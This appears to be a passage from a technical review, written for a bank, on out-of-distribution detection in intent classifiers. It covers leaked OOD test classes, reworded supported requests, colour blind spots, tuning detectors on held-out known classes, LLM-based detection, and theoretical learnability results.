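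A detector can also look far worse than it is if the "OOD" test class was in the model's training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on a collection of scanned documents, with memos as the "OOD" class, and measured an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The model had trained on memos. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911 on them. If the bank treats one of its 77 supported classes as OOD for a test, it must retrain the classifier without that class, not just relabel the test messages.

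Balachandran also gives a warning sign for this error. A simple classifier trained with the labels separates the supposed OOD class almost perfectly, while every detector that doesn't use labels scores below 0.65. The sign appeared in 18 of 20 settings with a deliberate leak and in 1 of 32 without one. It appeared in only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard for other reasons. Standard pairs can have a different flaw. Earlier work on ImageNet that Balachandran cites found that more than half the images in some popular OOD test sets show objects from known classes.

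### Supported requests in new wording

Most intent datasets take their ID test messages from the same source as their training messages. *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches* (Khosla and Gangadharaiah, 2022) instead matches classes across datasets by hand. For example, CLINC150 and ROSTD both have a class for setting alarms, but one CLINC150 message is "tomorrow i would like an alarm for 9 tomorrow", while one from ROSTD is "wake me up after 2 hours". A detector trains on one dataset's wording and is tested on the other's. The OOD queries are the same in both tests.

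They built two benchmarks this way, one with 14 classes from CLINC150 and one with 12 classes from HWU64, another collection of requests to an assistant. The table shows F1 averaged over all classes, first with familiar wording and then with new wording. The first three methods train the classifier without OOD examples.

| Method | 14 CLINC150 classes | 12 HWU64 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.5 → 72.9 | 86.9 → 80.4 |
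| Mahalanobis distance | 92.4 → 73.2 | 92.3 → 84.5 |
| ADB's learned boundaries | 89.1 → 71.9 | 88.8 → 84.7 |
| ODIST's rewrites | 90.5 → 72.3 | 90.0 → 83.2 |
| Zhan and colleagues' mixtures and borrowed sentences | 92.5 → 59.7 | 93.6 → 80.5 |

Every method scored worse on unfamiliar wording. The one trained on mixtures and borrowed sentences dropped the most, although it had the highest score in both columns on familiar wording.

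Almost all the new errors were supported requests that the detector rejected. The OOD queries didn't change, so recall didn't either, and any fall in F1 on the OOD class must come from false positives. On the CLINC150 classes, F1 for the method with mixtures fell from 97.0 to 89.3, which implies that its false positive rate rose by about 40 percentage points. The same calculation gives a rise of about 28 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 26 for ODIST, so not every method that uses artificial examples has a larger rise than the Mahalanobis distance.

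Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that detectors draw tighter boundaries around the known classes than ordinary classifiers do. In one run with the Mahalanobis distance, the classifier got 2 of the 30 reworded questions about dates wrong when it had to choose a known class, and 24 wrong when it could also reject messages. Mixtures may make this worse, since they train the classifier to reject the space around each class, where unusual wordings are likely to be. The paper doesn't test that explanation. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from matching classes between two datasets, which rarely define a class in exactly the same way.

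Training on fewer messages lowered scores only slightly under these conditions. On the HWU64 classes, the Mahalanobis detector scored 84.5 on new wording when trained on all the data, about 420 messages per class, and 82.2 when trained on ten per class. For the bank, a few hundred supported messages from a new source, such as emails or transcribed calls, might therefore help more than thousands of extra messages from the chat window. The experiments didn't test that mixture, but the bank can easily try it.

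### The same kind of input in a different colour

Recall can also vary within one kind of OOD input. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. One skin-lesion classifier was trained on photographs without pen marks, so photographs with ink on the skin were OOD. The Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink, which resembles a lesion, than on black ink.

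This is the opposite of what one would expect if inputs were easier to detect the less they resembled the known data. To check that colour was the cause, the researchers recoloured the colour charts in some of the photographs. They then altered the known class instead, using chest X-rays, where the heart is bright. A detector initially found added bright squares more easily than dark ones, but after the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to find.

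AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points from similar to dissimilar colours for detectors that use the network's hidden layers, and by 1.5 points for those that use its outputs or the last layer before them. This is probably because colour varies a lot among the known images, so the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to an unusual colour. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods, but varying the colours during training gave inconsistent results.

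Anthony and colleagues tried 3,795 combinations of settings across all the methods and report each detector with its best ones, so the absolute scores are probably optimistic. They also left out models such as CLIP, which may have seen these public images in training. Most of the OOD images differ in background and not in meaning, since a lesion with ink beside it is still malignant or benign. Failing to detect these images still matters, because purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9.

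Text detectors may have similar blind spots. For example, they might flag "can I get a mortgage" but not "can I get a mortgage on my card". The bank can look for these by varying one feature of an OOD message at a time, such as its length, its politeness or whether it mentions a card, and comparing the scores. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) automates this idea for images by generating variations of an OOD test set. One reason for doing this is that at least seven detectors could tell CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers almost perfectly, which made it impossible to rank them.

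### Tuning on known classes that play the part of OOD

Many detectors have settings besides the threshold, and developers usually tune them on some OOD dataset. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show that the ranking of leading image detectors can change with the dataset chosen for tuning. Their alternative needs only the classifier's own training data:

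1. Pick some known classes at random and remove them.
2. Train a new classifier on the rest, and treat the removed classes as OOD.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the settings with the best average AUROC over all of them.
4. Use those settings with the original classifier, which knows every class.

For CIFAR-10, the method used 50 classifiers, each trained with one to five of the ten classes removed. Averaging over many choices of removed classes makes the settings depend less on any one class.

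The benefit was clearest for detectors with several settings, such as VRA, which has three. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, VRA's AUROC was 86.2 when tuned on removed classes, 85.7 when tuned on slightly distorted known images and 71.8 when tuned on random noise.

A more demanding test compares tuning on removed classes with tuning on real OOD data that a benchmark's designers chose for that purpose. Mondal and colleagues call the results generally comparable. But for VRA and PLF, a detector with seven settings, tuning on removed classes gave lower scores on far OOD images in all eight comparisons, by up to 3.4 points. On near OOD images the results were mixed, and tuning on removed classes gave PLF higher scores in three of four cases. This makes sense, because the removed classes come from the same collection as the known ones and are therefore near OOD themselves.

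That bias is reasonable for a bank, whose difficult messages are also near OOD. The bank has 77 classes to choose from, and retraining a small text classifier 50 times is practical. It could add a few off-topic messages to the tuning data to avoid losing recall on them. Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional image networks, so the bank would need to check that the benefit holds for text.

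### Do generated examples still add anything?

The simplest alternative to making OOD examples is to measure distance in the embedding space of a good language model. In Khosla and Gangadharaiah's tests, Mahalanobis distance in BERT's embedding space came within 0.1 and 1.3 points of the method that uses mixtures on familiar wording, and outperformed it by 13.5 and 4.0 points on new wording. Xu, Kang and Lü's multi-cluster detector also uses no OOD examples, and measures distance with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder. They report that it outperformed every method they compared it with.

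Another option compares two language models, one general and one further trained on supported requests:

$$s(x)=\log p_{general}(x)-\log p_{adapted}(x)$$

If the extra training made a message much more probable, the score is low and the message is probably ID. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses this likelihood ratio as its main baseline because the ratio is a strong method that needs no OOD data. The paper also finds that near OOD text is substantially harder to detect than far OOD text, so these methods don't remove the bank's main difficulty.

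One of Balachandran's tests suggests that OOD examples could help with those cases. The unseen class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. Detectors that had only ID data scored between 0.51 and 0.60, little better than guessing, while a linear classifier given labelled posts from the unseen class reached 0.88. The posts therefore contained the information needed to recognise them, but the detectors didn't learn from ID data alone which differences mattered. Generated examples can help in this way only if they differ from the known classes in the same way as the real ones do.

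The other alternative is to ask a current language model directly. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), the prompt includes the preceding conversation, the list of intents, and an out-of-scope option.

Rodrigues and Vas found that Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged far more of CLINC150's OOD queries than RoBERTa did, but the two had very different false positive rates, so the comparison doesn't show which is the better detector. The published recall and F1 scores imply that Claude wrongly flagged about 3.5% of supported requests and RoBERTa only about 0.2%. RoBERTa had learned "other" as one more class, with roughly 250 of the 15,250 training examples, and predicted it too rarely. With a threshold that allowed 3.5% false positives, RoBERTa would have caught more OOD queries, though the results don't show how many. Claude may also have been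 trained on CLINC150, which the paper doesn't discuss. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

At the paper's price of 25 cents per thousand requests, a bank with a million messages a month would pay $250. The delay is a bigger obstacle, since one request in twenty took longer than about 1.8 seconds. The language model also adapts more easily when the bank's services change. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150 into two sets of 75 classes and trained RoBERTa on one. It scored 0% on the other set because it could not output those labels, while Claude reached 93.9% when given the new list. A detector trained on generated examples also has to be corrected when services change. If the bank starts to offer joint accounts, every joint-account message in the detector's "other" class becomes contamination, and the bank has to delete those messages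 and retrain.

Generated examples probably still improve a small, fast detector. ODIST's rewrites improved learned boundaries by a few points on Banking, and recent detectors such as DROID still train on mixtures. But most of those gains are in scores that combine all kinds of OOD message, from tests where the supported messages use familiar wording. No published test seems to compare a detector trained on generated examples with a current language model at the same false positive rate. The bank can run this comparison with the protocol above, and include a combination in which the small detector passes only the messages it is unsure about to the larger model.

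### What theory says about arbitrary OOD inputs

A detector trained only on ID data must rely on some assumption about where OOD inputs can be. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that OOD detection cannot be learned in several general settings and give conditions under which it can. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend both the impossibility results and the conditions for learnability.

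In their setting, the learner receives as many ID examples as it asks for and no OOD ones. If a share α of the inputs in use is OOD, the detector's risk is

$$R=(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{ID})+\alpha\,P(\text{accept}\mid\text{OOD})$$

Detection is learnable if, with enough ID examples, the risk gets as close as desired to the lowest possible value, with probability as close as desired to 1. It is uniformly learnable if the same sample size is enough for every problem the assumptions allow. If it is only non-uniformly learnable, the learner eventually succeeds, but the number of examples it needs can't be known in advance.

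| Assumption | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs occupy separate regions | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes, and uniformly if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| Separate regions, and the density of ID or OOD inputs changes smoothly | Yes, and uniformly if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| Separate regions, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions |
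| Separate regions, and the ID region is convex with a continuous distribution | Yes, but not uniformly |

The first row is the discouraging one because supported and unsupported messages can be arbitrarily close together, even if no message is both. Any finite set of supported messages leaves gaps between them, and without a further assumption, an unsupported kind of message could fall in any of those gaps.

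For their positive results, Garov and Chaudhuri use a cautious rule that accepts an input only if the training examples and the assumptions together imply that it is not OOD. With a gap of τ, this rule becomes a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts messages within τ of some training message and flags all others. The detector never accepts an OOD input, and its false positives become rarer as supported messages accumulate.

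The detector can need an enormous number of training messages. Suppose the ID data fill a region three times as wide as the gap in every direction, and we divide that region into cells one gap wide. There are 9 cells in two dimensions and about 3.5 billion in 20, and the detector needs a training message near almost every cell that customers' messages fall in. Real messages fill far less of the space, and the theorems cover the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

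The convexity assumption contradicts mixup, which labels the average of two supported messages OOD. If the ID region is convex, that average is ID and a detector should accept it. Which view is closer to the truth depends on the encoder and the classes, and neither the theorems nor the mixtures can show which is closer for a particular bank.

Training on generated examples also assumes that real OOD messages will resemble them. The alternative is to assume a gap between supported and OOD messages, which the bank can check using the OOD messages it has already labelled. It measures the distance from each one to the nearest supported training message, and does the same for supported messages kept out of training. If most of the overdraft requests are as close as the held-out supported messages, no nearest-neighbour threshold will separate them in that encoder. The bank then needs either a different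 encoder or examples it can use to train this one to tell them apart.
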